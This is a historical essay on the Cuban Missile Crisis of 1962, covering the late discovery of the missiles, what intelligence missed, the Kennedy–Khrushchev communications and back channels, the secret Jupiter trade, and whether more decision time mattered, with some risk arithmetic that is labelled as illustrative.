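By 27 October, American analysts believed that five of the six MRBM sites were fully operational and that the sixth would be ready the next day. The commander of the Soviet missile troops in Cuba gave a much lower figure, saying that only six to eight missiles were operational when the order to dismantle them arrived on the 28th (Norris 2012, *A Nuclear Order of Battle*). Norris adds that nobody knows exactly how ready those missiles were. The two sides may have used different standards for "operational", but the American figure was probably too high. If so, on the most dangerous day of the crisis the committee thought it had less time than it did.

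### Why the discovery came late

On 19 September the intelligence agencies approved, without dissent, a formal estimate of the Soviet build-up in Cuba. They thought its main purpose was to protect Castro's government from the United States. They judged that placing missiles there that could hit American targets "would be incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it." The Soviet Union had never placed such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites, and the agencies thought its leaders would expect a dangerous American reaction. They did see a military advantage for Moscow in such missiles and recommended watching for them.

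Lehman calls the analysts' judgment of how much risk Moscow would accept "gravely in error." He points out that they had no evidence at the time that medium-range ballistic missiles were on the way. They did have evidence that the Soviet program in Cuba was moving much faster than earlier Soviet arms deliveries, and that Soviet soldiers were probably operating the new weapons. They also had a precedent from August, when submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea.

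Years of false alarms had made analysts skeptical. The CIA's files held 211 reports from before 1962 of missile activity in Cuba, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. In September 1962 the agency circulated 882 reports on events inside Cuba. Many described real anti-aircraft missiles, which an untrained observer could easily confuse with offensive missiles. From mid-August, analysts had orders to check any report of a missile base against photographs before publishing it.

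McCone reached the right conclusion from the same evidence. He spent most of September on the French Riviera and cabled his doubts to Washington. "Difficult for me to rationalize extensive costly defenses being established in Cuba," he wrote on 10 September, and he suggested that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to hide something like MRBMs. According to the U.S. State Department, he told Bundy on 5 October that an offensive base in Cuba was probable rather than merely possible, and Bundy disagreed.

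McCone had an argument about Soviet motives but no sighting of a missile. He and others also wrongly expected the MRBMs to arrive after the air defenses were finished, so officials who took him seriously could still think they had time. The first MRBM equipment probably reached San Cristobal around 17 September, when many of the anti-aircraft sites were still incomplete.

No U-2 photographed the San Cristobal area between 29 August and 14 October. Officials and later writers have explained this 46-day gap in several ways.

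Caution about losing a plane is one explanation for the limited U-2 coverage of Cuba. On 30 August a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and on 8 September another was lost over China. Two days later senior officials met at the White House to review the flights over Cuba, where photographs had just revealed anti-aircraft missiles that could shoot down a U-2. CIA proposed two long flights to cover the rest of the island. According to *Memorandum from McCone, February 27* (1963), Rusk accepted the need to photograph eastern Cuba and the Isle of Pines but objected to combining those passes with long legs over international waters, which would attract attention. The officials settled on four shorter flights. Two stayed outside Cuban airspace, and the other two avoided the known anti-aircraft sites.

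Weather also contributed to the gap. The four flights took 26 days, from 12 September to 7 October, and the targets were too cloudy on 20 of them. A reconnaissance satellite also photographed mostly cloud. But the four flights could not have found the missiles even under clear skies, because they avoided the anti-aircraft sites that the Soviets had put around the missile areas. Better weather would only have let the program finish sooner and brought forward the decision about where to fly next.

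Secrecy inside the government added to the delay. Few analysts working on Cuba were cleared to know the U-2 routes. The analysts had asked for photographs of San Cristobal but did not know that nobody had scheduled a flight there. From late September they also needed approval from the agency heads to publish anything about offensive weapons in Cuba. Lehman thinks Kennedy might otherwise have heard of suspicious activity at San Cristobal just over a week earlier.

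Lehman attributes the restriction to the agency heads, but in a covering note he mentions his attempt "to write around the President's role" in that part of the study. Cline's memorandum describes orders from Kennedy himself, several weeks before the discovery, under which Cline stopped photo interpreters from circulating findings on new offensive weapons without his approval. Kennedy had reason to worry about leaks in an election season because he had publicly drawn a line between offensive and defensive weapons.

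The Los Angeles Times (1992), reporting on a CIA seminar, describes analysts who discounted growing evidence until a lucky flight proved them wrong. That description fits the September estimate but is less fair to the analysts who matched the two convoy reports and asked for photographs of the right area. The decision of 10 September probably mattered more than the estimate or the weather, because it kept the planes away from the only places where they could have found anything. The officials who made it had seen no report of an MRBM, and their fear for the planes proved reasonable when an anti-aircraft missile destroyed a U-2 on 27 October.

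If Lehman's date of 17 September is right, the United States lost at most 27 days to the gap, because no earlier flight could have photographed MRBM equipment at San Cristobal. A flight over San Cristobal on 29 September, when a U-2 photographed the Isle of Pines to the south, might have found the equipment about two weeks sooner.

### What the photographs could not show

Between 16 and 19 October, analysts used further photography to identify the type of missile, find the IRBM sites and locate the second group of MRBMs. They worked quickly because they already had an aircraft developed years earlier, trained interpreters, and information on Soviet missiles from Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, the CIA's best Soviet source. But several important facts were still unknown after the crisis ended.

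The most important thing intelligence missed was the warheads. On 20 October the agencies reported no direct evidence of nuclear weapons in Cuba and thought they were unlikely to obtain any, but they advised officials to assume that warheads would be available once the missiles were ready. Photo interpreters looking for storage buildings found several under construction, but the MRBM warheads were elsewhere. According to Norris, the cargo ship *Indigirka* had landed 90 warheads at Mariel on 4 October, and Soviet troops kept the 36 for the MRBMs in vans parked near the missile sites. Another 68 arrived on 23 October, the day before the quarantine took effect.

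McNamara did not believe that the nuclear warheads had arrived in Cuba, and American officials learned the details only decades later. With the warheads nearby, an air strike that missed a few launchers would have been more dangerous than he knew. A longer crisis would probably not have settled whether the warheads were there, because a photograph of an ordinary van does not show what is inside.

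Finding the missiles earlier might have kept the warheads out of Cuba. In October, ten days passed between the U-2 flight and the start of the quarantine. At that pace, a flight would have had to find the missiles by 24 September for American ships to be in position when the *Indigirka* arrived. By then the MRBM equipment had been at San Cristobal for about a week, and cloud prevented any successful flight over Cuba until the 26th. Choosing a bolder route on 10 September would probably not have been enough.

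Washington also greatly underestimated the number of Soviet soldiers in Cuba. On 18 September the CIA told Kennedy that there would soon be about 4,200 Soviet technicians on the island. Soviet participants disclosed at a 1989 conference in Moscow that the real total was about ten times as high. Better counts of ships, camps and vehicles could have reduced the error, but not within a few days. The true number mattered most for an invasion, in which American troops would have met a much larger Soviet force than their commanders expected. The larger force also made an air strike more likely to kill too many Soviet soldiers for Khrushchev to ignore.

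Some of those soldiers had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. On 19 October the analysts mentioned refugee reports of short-range rockets but had no photograph to confirm them. They did not know that nuclear warheads for such weapons were already in Cuba. American officials learned this at a conference in 1992. Norris thinks an American landing was one of the likelier ways for a nuclear war to begin, because Soviet units under pressure might have fired these weapons at the invaders.

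More reconnaissance could have found the launchers, but it could not have shown who was allowed to fire them. Norris reports a Soviet account in which Khrushchev gave the commander in Cuba permission to use tactical weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, then withdrew that permission after Kennedy's speech on 22 October. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev ever gave it.

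The quarantine was more dangerous than American officials knew, because each of the four diesel submarines the Soviet Union had sent toward Cuba carried one nuclear torpedo among its ordinary ones. Heitchue's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) lists these nuclear torpedoes among the main intelligence misses. The navy hunted the submarines and forced one to surface on 27 October. American ships could track a submarine and signal to it, but they could not tell what kind of torpedo it carried. The nuclear torpedoes became widely known in the West only around 2002.

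## How did Washington and Moscow communicate?

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line during the crisis, as the hotline between their capitals opened only in 1963. They wrote to each other through their embassies and exchanged at least ten messages between 22 and 28 October 1962. A letter was delivered by hand to an embassy, where the staff translated it, put it into code and telegraphed it home. The leaders published their messages when this was too slow, and used intermediaries when they needed secrecy.

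### The letters and their delays

A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, which suggests that the staff needed more than two hours to translate the letter and prepare it for sending. According to the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a collection of official documents, the first part arrived in Washington at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. The White House received the letter at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the messenger reached the embassy.

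The ExComm began its morning meeting that day seventeen minutes after the letter reached the embassy, and nobody in the room knew that Khrushchev had sent a proposal. The members discussed whether to extend the blockade to fuel, whether to photograph Cuba at night, and what Stevenson should ask for at the United Nations. Kennedy said that only an invasion or a trade would remove the missiles. Bundy expected that if short talks failed, they would have to either widen the blockade or bomb.

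The pace had been similar on 23 October. The embassy telegraphed Khrushchev's reply to the president's speech at 5 p.m. Moscow time, according to HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962). Kennedy's answer, in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), went out almost nine hours later, when it was nearly two in the morning in Moscow. The best-documented times, all converted to Washington time, are these:

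| Message | Sent, delivered or broadcast | Received or answered |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct, Khrushchev | Embassy telegraphs it at 10 a.m. | Kennedy's answer leaves at 6:51 p.m. |
| 26 Oct, Khrushchev | Reaches the embassy at 9:43 a.m. | White House has it at 9:15 p.m. |
| 27 Oct, Khrushchev | Radio Moscow broadcasts it at 10 a.m. | Kennedy reads parts of it aloud at the meeting that began at 10 a.m. |
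| 27 Oct, Kennedy | State Department telegraphs it at 8:05 p.m. | Khrushchev answers by radio the next morning |
| 28 Oct, Khrushchev | Radio Moscow broadcasts it at about 9 a.m. | White House releases Kennedy's answer at 4:35 p.m. |

A letter could also be more hostile than its sender's actions. Kennedy took Khrushchev's angry letter of 24 October to mean that the Soviet ships were coming through. But Khrushchev had ordered them to turn back before he sent it, as Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) explains, and they did so more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line. The danger at sea was already falling when Kennedy replied the next day that he regretted that Khrushchev still did not seem to understand what had led the United States to act (Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

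### The messages of 26 and 27 October

In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev proposed to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba would carry no arms. He wrote that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba or support an invasion, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear." He added that the question of armaments would also disappear if there were no threat to Cuba, but he did not explicitly offer to remove the missiles.

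Khrushchev's message of 27 October was much more definite. He offered to remove from Cuba the weapons that Kennedy regarded as offensive if the United States removed its "analogous means" from Turkey. The Soviet Union would promise not to invade Turkey, and the United States would make the same promise about Cuba. Inspectors trusted by the United Nations Security Council would check both withdrawals, with the permission of Cuba and Turkey. He suggested two or three weeks for the work and no more than a month. He asked for more than he had the day before, but this was also the first message in which he plainly offered to withdraw the missiles.

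The White House had held the complete letter of 26 October for less than thirteen hours and had not yet answered it. Kennedy's advisers did not know why the terms had changed. In the State Department record of that morning's meeting, Bundy suggested that hard-line officials in Moscow wanted to block the earlier offer. Dillon thought the change might be a stalling tactic, and Kennedy suspected that Khrushchev was using a stream of proposals to cover continued work on the missile sites. Former Soviet officials later said that Robert Kennedy had suggested a trade to Dobrynin on the evening of the 26th, but the State Department found no first-hand record of such a meeting.

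Broadcasting his message saved Khrushchev perhaps half a day but made his terms harder to accept. Kennedy complained that he could no longer talk privately to the Turks about missiles he considered obsolete. The Turkish government had issued a statement calling the proposal inconceivable before the morning meeting ended.

Kennedy first answered with a press statement about the continuing build-up in Cuba. That evening he sent a formal reply accepting the outline of the earlier letter (Kennedy, 1962, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*). The Soviets would first have to stop work on the bases and make the weapons inoperable under United Nations arrangements. After they removed the weapons, Kennedy would end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion.

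Kennedy responded indirectly to Khrushchev's message of 27 October, though accounts of the crisis often say he simply ignored it. His reply did not mention Turkey, but it said he would consider with his allies "any useful proposals" concerning NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He also warned that linking Cuba to wider questions of European security would make the crisis worse. The White House gave the reply to the Soviet Embassy and the press but, according to a note to its published text, did not release Khrushchev's letter of 26 October. The public therefore could not compare Kennedy's terms with that letter.

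### Bolshakov, Scali and Feklisov

Kennedy's main private contact with Khrushchev before the crisis was Georgi Bolshakov. The State Department's *Kennedy-Khrushchev Exchanges* lists him as editor of *USSR* magazine and a counselor at the Soviet Embassy. He was also a military intelligence officer, and he had met Robert Kennedy regularly since 1961. In the autumn of 1962 he passed on an assurance that the Soviet weapons going to Cuba were defensive. After the U-2 photographs showed this was false, the Kennedys no longer trusted the channel. Bolshakov had little to do with the settlement, but his assurance added to the sense of betrayal Robert Kennedy expressed to Dobrynin on 23 October.

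On 26 October, the ABC News correspondent John Scali had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington, who used the name Fomin. Scali reported to the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement in which the Soviets would dismantle the bases under United Nations supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Rusk took this as the first concrete Soviet offer. On his instructions, Scali told Feklisov that evening that the American government saw "real possibilities" in the idea and that time was very short.

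Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, compare this story with Feklisov's cables to Moscow. In the cables, Scali is the one who fears war. He warns that the United States is planning air strikes and a landing within 48 hours, then wonders aloud why Castro could not offer to dismantle the missiles in return for a guarantee. Feklisov also had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which he would hardly have needed to do if Moscow had chosen Scali as a channel. Fursenko and Naftali conclude that the Soviet government did not initiate the proposal. They also reject Feklisov's later claim that the two men had not discussed a settlement at lunch, because his own cable contradicts it. It is still unclear which of them raised the idea.

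The lunch influenced how Washington read Khrushchev's letter, but it could not have influenced the letter itself, which had reached the American embassy almost four hours earlier. The ExComm treated Scali's three points as the details of Khrushchev's vaguer proposal, and so believed that Khrushchev had offered to remove the missiles. This misunderstanding helped, because it encouraged Kennedy to propose terms that Khrushchev was willing to accept. Kennedy was more careful at first, telling British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan on 26 October that the reported Russian conversations were "rather unofficial and unreliable."

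### U Thant and the Cordier plan

U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, dealt openly with both governments. He asked the Soviet Union to suspend arms shipments to Cuba and the United States to leave ships alone while the two sides negotiated. Khrushchev agreed and said he would keep his ships out of the area for the time being. Kennedy told Macmillan that this was a small concession, since Khrushchev had no ships there anyway. Still, U Thant's request gave Khrushchev a reason to avoid the blockade without accepting that it was legal.

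On 27 October, three days after the quarantine had begun, Ball pointed out to the ExComm that the Soviets did not know how far the quarantine zone extended. Kennedy agreed to ask U Thant to tell them this as well. Without this information, the captain of a Soviet tanker then approaching Cuba could not know when he was about to cause a confrontation.

U Thant made less progress on the missiles themselves. Stevenson wanted a halt to construction and a guarantee that the finished missiles could not fire. The Pentagon's preliminary estimate was that the United Nations would need close to 500 people to watch the ports, airfields and missile sites. One of U Thant's aides was sure the Soviets would not let inspectors look at the missiles. When U Thant asked Soviet Ambassador Valerian Zorin to have the work stopped, Zorin asked how anyone could rely on American intelligence. But U Thant pressed for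 the bargain that later became the public settlement, an American promise not to attack Cuba if the Soviets dismantled the bases.

Rusk later described another plan involving U Thant, which Kennedy approved on 27 October but never used. Rusk had prepared a statement in which U Thant would propose removing the missiles from both Cuba and Turkey. Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, would give it to U Thant only on a signal from Washington. Kennedy could then have accepted a public trade as a request from the United Nations rather than a demand from Moscow.

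Rusk did not reveal this plan until 1987, and the story depends mainly on his memory. It is plausible, because Kennedy had argued all day that a trade would look reasonable to most of the world. But even if Rusk remembered correctly, preparing a statement did not commit Kennedy to using it.

### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

The channel between Robert Kennedy and Soviet ambassador Dobrynin mattered most, although it had already caused trouble. *Meeting on the Soviet Union* explains that a September letter from Khrushchev suggested Soviet leaders had misunderstood what Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin about a nuclear test ban. On 23 October, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he had come without instructions from the president, which Dobrynin could hardly have believed.

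Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of 27 October with exact instructions. Rusk had suggested telling Khrushchev that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey, while insisting that there could be no public bargain. The accounts collected by the National Security Archive differ about who heard Rusk's suggestion. Bundy named nine people: the two Kennedys, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson, Sorensen and himself. Sorensen remembered six, and Rusk listed five. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people knew besides himself and his brother. Taylor and Dillon, who were also ExComm members, are missing even from Bundy's list, which is the longest.

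Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and met him at the Justice Department half an hour later. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported the conversation to Moscow that night. Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, gave his version three days later. Both men wrote that Dobrynin was the one who brought up Turkey, but they described the answer differently:

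| Subject | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey | The president is ready to agree; removal needs four or five months and must stay secret | No deal is possible and NATO must decide; someone has crossed out a sentence mentioning four or five months |
| Promise not to invade | In return for halting work and making the missiles unusable | In return for removing the weapons and ending Cuban subversion in Latin America |
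| Deadline | An answer on Sunday if possible, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" | A commitment by Sunday, or "drastic consequences" |
| Result of an American attack | The Soviets would respond in Europe and a real war would begin | The Soviets might retaliate, and Russians as well as Americans would die |

Dobrynin's account of what was said about the Jupiters is more reliable than Robert Kennedy's. Dobrynin wrote within hours of the meeting, for a government that would act on his report. Kennedy wrote after the danger had eased and had a secret to protect. But the crossed-out sentence in his memorandum gives the same period of four or five months.

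Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin again on 30 October. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" on the missiles in Turkey. But he returned a letter in which Khrushchev had put the matter in writing, because he wanted to discuss it only orally. Kennedy denied the deal in his memorandum, dated the same day, to Rusk, who had proposed the assurance.

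Robert Kennedy's and Dobrynin's accounts of the threat are closer. Robert Kennedy set a one-day deadline, and both men recorded him as saying it was not an ultimatum. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, quoted by the National Security Archive, point out that he weakened the threat by predicting that the Soviet Union would retaliate. They think he was asking for help in avoiding a war neither side wanted. According to Dobrynin's cable, he also complained of generals who were "itching for a fight." Khrushchev's memoirs go further, claiming that Robert Kennedy feared the army might seize power. Rusk rejected this as either a misunderstanding or a deliberate distortion, and Dobrynin's cable does not mention a coup.

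### Khrushchev's decision to withdraw

Khrushchev was probably prepared to withdraw the missiles before he heard about the assurance on Turkey. Vladimir Malin, a senior Communist Party official, took notes at meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet Union's top leadership body, and Russian archivists published them about forty years later. According to these notes, Khrushchev told his colleagues on 25 October that he could remove missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. If so, his demand about Turkey two days later was an attempt to get better terms rather than a condition he was determined to keep.

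On 28 October the Presidium discussed Kennedy's letter. Fursenko and Naftali argued in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997) that Khrushchev had decided to accept its terms before Dobrynin's report of Robert Kennedy's message arrived. In his memoirs Khrushchev treated that report as the climax of the crisis, but he was recalling it years later. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky remembered that the report made the meeting more anxious, as did a mistaken warning that Kennedy was about to speak on television again. Robert Kennedy's message may therefore have affected how quickly Khrushchev answered more than what he decided.

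Khrushchev had good reason to avoid the embassies. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer on Sunday, and it was already Sunday afternoon in Moscow. Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's reply at about 9 a.m. Washington time. If a copy had gone to the embassy at that time and taken as long as his letter of 26 October, it would have reached the White House at about 8:30 p.m. The Soviet news agency TASS transmitted an official English text, Khrushchev's *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy answered the broadcast without waiting for the official copy (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

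An ExComm planning group had partly foreseen this on 25 October. In a paper in the State Department collection, the group wrote that if the Soviets thought an American attack was imminent, they might offer at the last minute to dismantle the bases in return for a face-saving concession. The group could not see how Moscow would time such an offer properly. Radio solved much of that problem, and it worked because Khrushchev could announce his withdrawal in public while leaving the question of Turkey to Dobrynin.

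Under the public terms, the Soviet Union would dismantle the weapons and ship them home under United Nations verification, while the United States would lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. Under the private terms, the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, and the last left in April 1963. The two governments carried out the public terms less completely. The UN inspections in Cuba never took place, and on 20 November Kennedy's advisers agreed not to give Khrushchev a formal promise against invasion, since he had not insisted on one.

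### The costs of private dealing

Khrushchev made the agreement without consulting Castro. On 26 October Castro had urged him to attack the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Two days later Castro learned from news reports that the missiles were leaving. Temple University's *Documents*, a list of sources on the crisis, includes two letters from Khrushchev to Castro, one from 28 October asking him not to sabotage the agreement and one from 30 October explaining why Khrushchev had made it.

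Khrushchev could hardly have won Castro's consent in a day, so leaving Castro out probably made the broadcast of 28 October possible. But the settlement depended on inspections that only Castro could permit, and he refused. In November Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan spent more than a week in Havana trying to repair relations. The historian Vladislav Zubok, writing in the same journal issue as Fursenko and Naftali, calls those talks a watershed between the two allies.

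Turkey was also left out. Its government publicly rejected a trade on the morning of 27 October, and that evening Kennedy secretly promised to remove the American missiles based there. He avoided an open dispute within NATO, but only by deciding on an ally's defenses without its knowledge.

The secrecy also distorted the history of the crisis. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy appears to tell Dobrynin that there could be no bargain and that the president had wanted the Jupiters gone anyway. Khrushchev stated plainly in his memoirs (1974) that Kennedy had promised to remove them in exchange, but American officials kept denying it. Bundy acknowledged the private assurance in 1988, though he still did not call it a deal.

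At a conference in Moscow the next year, Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal. *Thirteen Days* was based on the diary, and Sorensen had removed the passage when he edited the book after Kennedy's death. Dobrynin's cable appeared in English only in 1994.

For about twenty-five years, the official American story was that Khrushchev had given up his missiles under pressure in return for little more than a promise not to invade Cuba. Rusk's often-repeated remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" at sea supported this impression, although the Soviet ships had turned back hundreds of miles away. Officials who studied the crisis for guidance could easily overestimate what threats had achieved and overlook the concession. Lyndon Johnson, who became president thirteen months later, was one of the advisers Kennedy had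 not told about it.

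## Would more or less time have changed the outcome?

Seven weeks after Khrushchev's broadcast, Kennedy (1962) said in *Television and Radio Interview* that the policy on Cuba took five or six days to work out and that the fifteen or so people he consulted often changed their views. If they had had to act in the first 24 hours, he added, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

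In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy wrote that he believed ExComm's course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks" if it had been forced to decide in twenty-four hours. He gave some of the credit to secrecy, which let the group argue without an audience. He thought leaders usually have as much time in a great crisis as ExComm had, but that a president also needs advisers who disagree with one another.

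The brothers had been through the same week and both had reason to praise the result, so their remarks are not independent evidence. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the literature, describes the early accounts as portraits of a heroic president and his brother. The recording of 16 October is better evidence, because President Kennedy did not yet know how the crisis would end. In it he says that the United States will certainly strike the missile sites.

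### What the first five days added

The idea of a blockade had already come up on the first day. Over the extra days, an attack came to look worse by comparison, as new photographs added targets, some missiles became ready to fire, and General Sweeney could not promise to destroy all the missiles. Some of what Kennedy called prudence therefore came from new information, and the group would have gained less from five days of argument without it.

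The armed forces also needed time. Robert Kennedy recalls McNamara telling the president, after the Joint Chiefs argued for an attack, that aircraft could be ready to bomb Cuba on Tuesday 23 October. If the president had chosen a large strike on the 17th, he might still have had several days to call it off. It is more dangerous when the government has to decide and act within a day, as in the case the president described in the interview.

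The assurance about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey is evidence that people can decide quickly and well on a question they have already considered for a long time, so slower decisions are not always better. Kennedy and a few advisers settled the assurance within hours on 27 October. According to *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy had been asking the State Department for eighteen months to arrange the missiles' removal, and he thought that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would protect Turkey better.

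In December, Kennedy said that the leaders of Congress would probably have chosen a blockade too if they had gone through the same five days as his advisers. When he briefed them on 22 October, shortly before his speech, several wanted stronger action. Robert Kennedy, who did not attend but saw his brother afterwards, names Senators Richard Russell of Georgia and J. William Fulbright of Arkansas among them. He says that others had doubts but agreed to keep quiet because the moment was so dangerous. The president later remarked that the leaders had reacted much as his own advisers had on the first Tuesday.

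This comparison is suggestive but weak, because the congressional leaders differed from the ExComm in more than how much time they had. They would not have to give the order to attack, and Kennedy said in the same interview that making speeches is much easier than making the final judgment. They also had less information, since the ExComm had spent days on estimates of sorties and casualties and on Thompson's views of how Khrushchev might react. Kennedy had already chosen a policy by the time the leaders heard about it.

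Some advisers who had the five days, including Bundy and the Joint Chiefs, still disagreed with him. More time gave the advisers a chance to change their minds, but they did not all move in the same direction.

### What waiting cost

Waiting was less dangerous in the first week than in the second, when American warships were at a quarantine line. But even during that first week, more missiles were becoming ready to fire and the secret was getting harder to keep. The crisis probably could not have stayed secret for a second week. By the weekend, so many officials knew of it that the president personally asked several newspapers to hold back details. On Monday morning they reported only that he would give a major speech and that the country faced a serious crisis.

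The military preparations after the speech also created risks. Welch and Blight (1987) report in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the United States rushed about 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft to Florida, including a third of the Air Force's tactical fighters worldwide. Nuclear-armed bombers flew in relays, one taking off whenever another landed.

The Soviet Union never put its forces on an alert comparable to the American one, which probably reduced the danger. But civilian leaders in Washington did not fully control the American alert. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, sent the order for its highest alert short of war uncoded, apparently on his own initiative. McNamara learned of this only at a conference in March 1987.

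Each side could also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. On the morning of 27 October, Robert Kennedy read an FBI report that Soviet personnel in New York were apparently getting ready to destroy sensitive documents because they expected the United States to take military action. He wondered why they would do this if Moscow wanted a settlement, although a frightened government might do the same as a hostile one.

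Extra days also let people correct mistakes. On 23 October the ExComm heard that Soviet and Cuban planes were standing wing tip to wing tip on their airfields, which made them easy targets. Kennedy asked Taylor to have a U-2 photograph the American airfields in Florida. The next day Kennedy saw from the pictures that the American planes were lined up the same way, and he ordered the Air Force to disperse them.

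### Three incidents on 27 October

The most serious incident for the ExComm that day was the loss of Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba. Soviet officers on the island shot it down with a missile without Moscow's approval, killing Anderson. Four days earlier, McNamara had told the group that American aircraft could attack an anti-aircraft site within two hours of a report that a plane had been shot down. In Robert Kennedy's account, nearly everyone at first agreed to bomb the sites early the next morning.

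The president held them back. He asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident and for a review of where each possible response might lead. He said the first step worried him less than "both sides escalating to the fourth and fifth step." The delay of less than a day was valuable because Khrushchev's broadcast the next morning removed the immediate pressure to retaliate.

On the same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia during what Welch and Blight call a routine air sampling mission. The pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had flown from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests and lost his way. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. He got back safely. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that the Soviet Union could easily have taken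 such a plane for a nuclear bomber.

The third incident involved B-59, one of the four Soviet submarines that each carried a nuclear torpedo. American destroyers dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals earlier in the week, but the submarine captains apparently never received it. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low, and the crew were suffering from heat and bad air.

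Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of this story, so it is unclear how close Savitsky came to firing.

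Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered any of these dangerous encounters. Better debate in the Cabinet Room could have improved the response to them but could hardly have prevented them. Maultsby's mission did not depend on the crisis, though the crisis made his mistake more dangerous. More days of reconnaissance flights and submarine hunting would probably have led to more such incidents, and to more false warnings like the one an American radar station gave on the morning of 28 October.

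### How risk adds up

Even a small daily risk adds up over a long crisis. If every day carries the same chance of disaster, *p*, independent of the other days, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, a hypothetical daily chance of 1% gives about 12% over 13 days and about 60% over 90 days. Nobody has measured the actual daily risk in October 1962.

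Kennedy's own guess was much higher. Allison, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes him as putting the probability of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even." Spread evenly over thirteen days, this means a daily chance of roughly 3% to 5%. But the risk was surely not even. It was higher on 27 October than during the secret week, and it fell sharply after the 28th, although the two governments went on arguing about bombers and inspection for weeks. The table compares several assumptions:

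| Assumed chance of disaster | Over 13 days | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every day (invented) | 12% | 60% |
| 10% on one day, 0.2% on each of the others (invented) | 12% | 25% |
| 3.1% every day, to match one in three over 13 days | 33% | 94% |
| 5.2% every day, to match even odds over 13 days | 50% | 99% |

The first two assumptions give the same risk over thirteen days but very different risks over ninety. A long crisis is much less dangerous if both sides can lower their alert levels and keep their forces apart while they talk. If they can't, the added risk from extra weeks of negotiation may outweigh the benefits.

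The same arithmetic helps with the choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose an immediate decision carries a 20% chance of war, five days of thought would cut this to 10%, and each day of waiting carries the invented 1% risk. Waiting five days and then deciding gives a total risk of about 14%, so waiting is safer. If another five days would only lower the risk of the decision from 10% to 8%, the total risk of waiting again would be about 12.5%, so it would be safer to decide on the fifth day and accept the 10% risk.

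These figures are also invented, but the pattern resembles the first week. By 20 October the group had compared the main options in detail, and Kennedy had less to gain from another week of argument than from the first few days.

### What research has found about time and good decisions

The crisis that led to the First World War lasted longer than the thirteen days of the missile crisis and ended much worse. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) studied diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia using content analysis, which involves sorting statements into categories and counting them. To test whether stress made leaders pay more attention to time, he split the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text and compared those from 29 July to 4 August with the earlier ones. He also expected leaders under stress to think more about the immediate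 future and less about the distant one.

Holsti found that in the last week before war in 1914, leaders increasingly believed their enemies could and would strike a rapid, crippling blow. No state had the means to do this. Leaders also came to see only one option for themselves, partly because their mobilization plans were so rigid. When the Kaiser tried at the last minute to attack only in the east, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told him that nobody could improvise an army of a million men.

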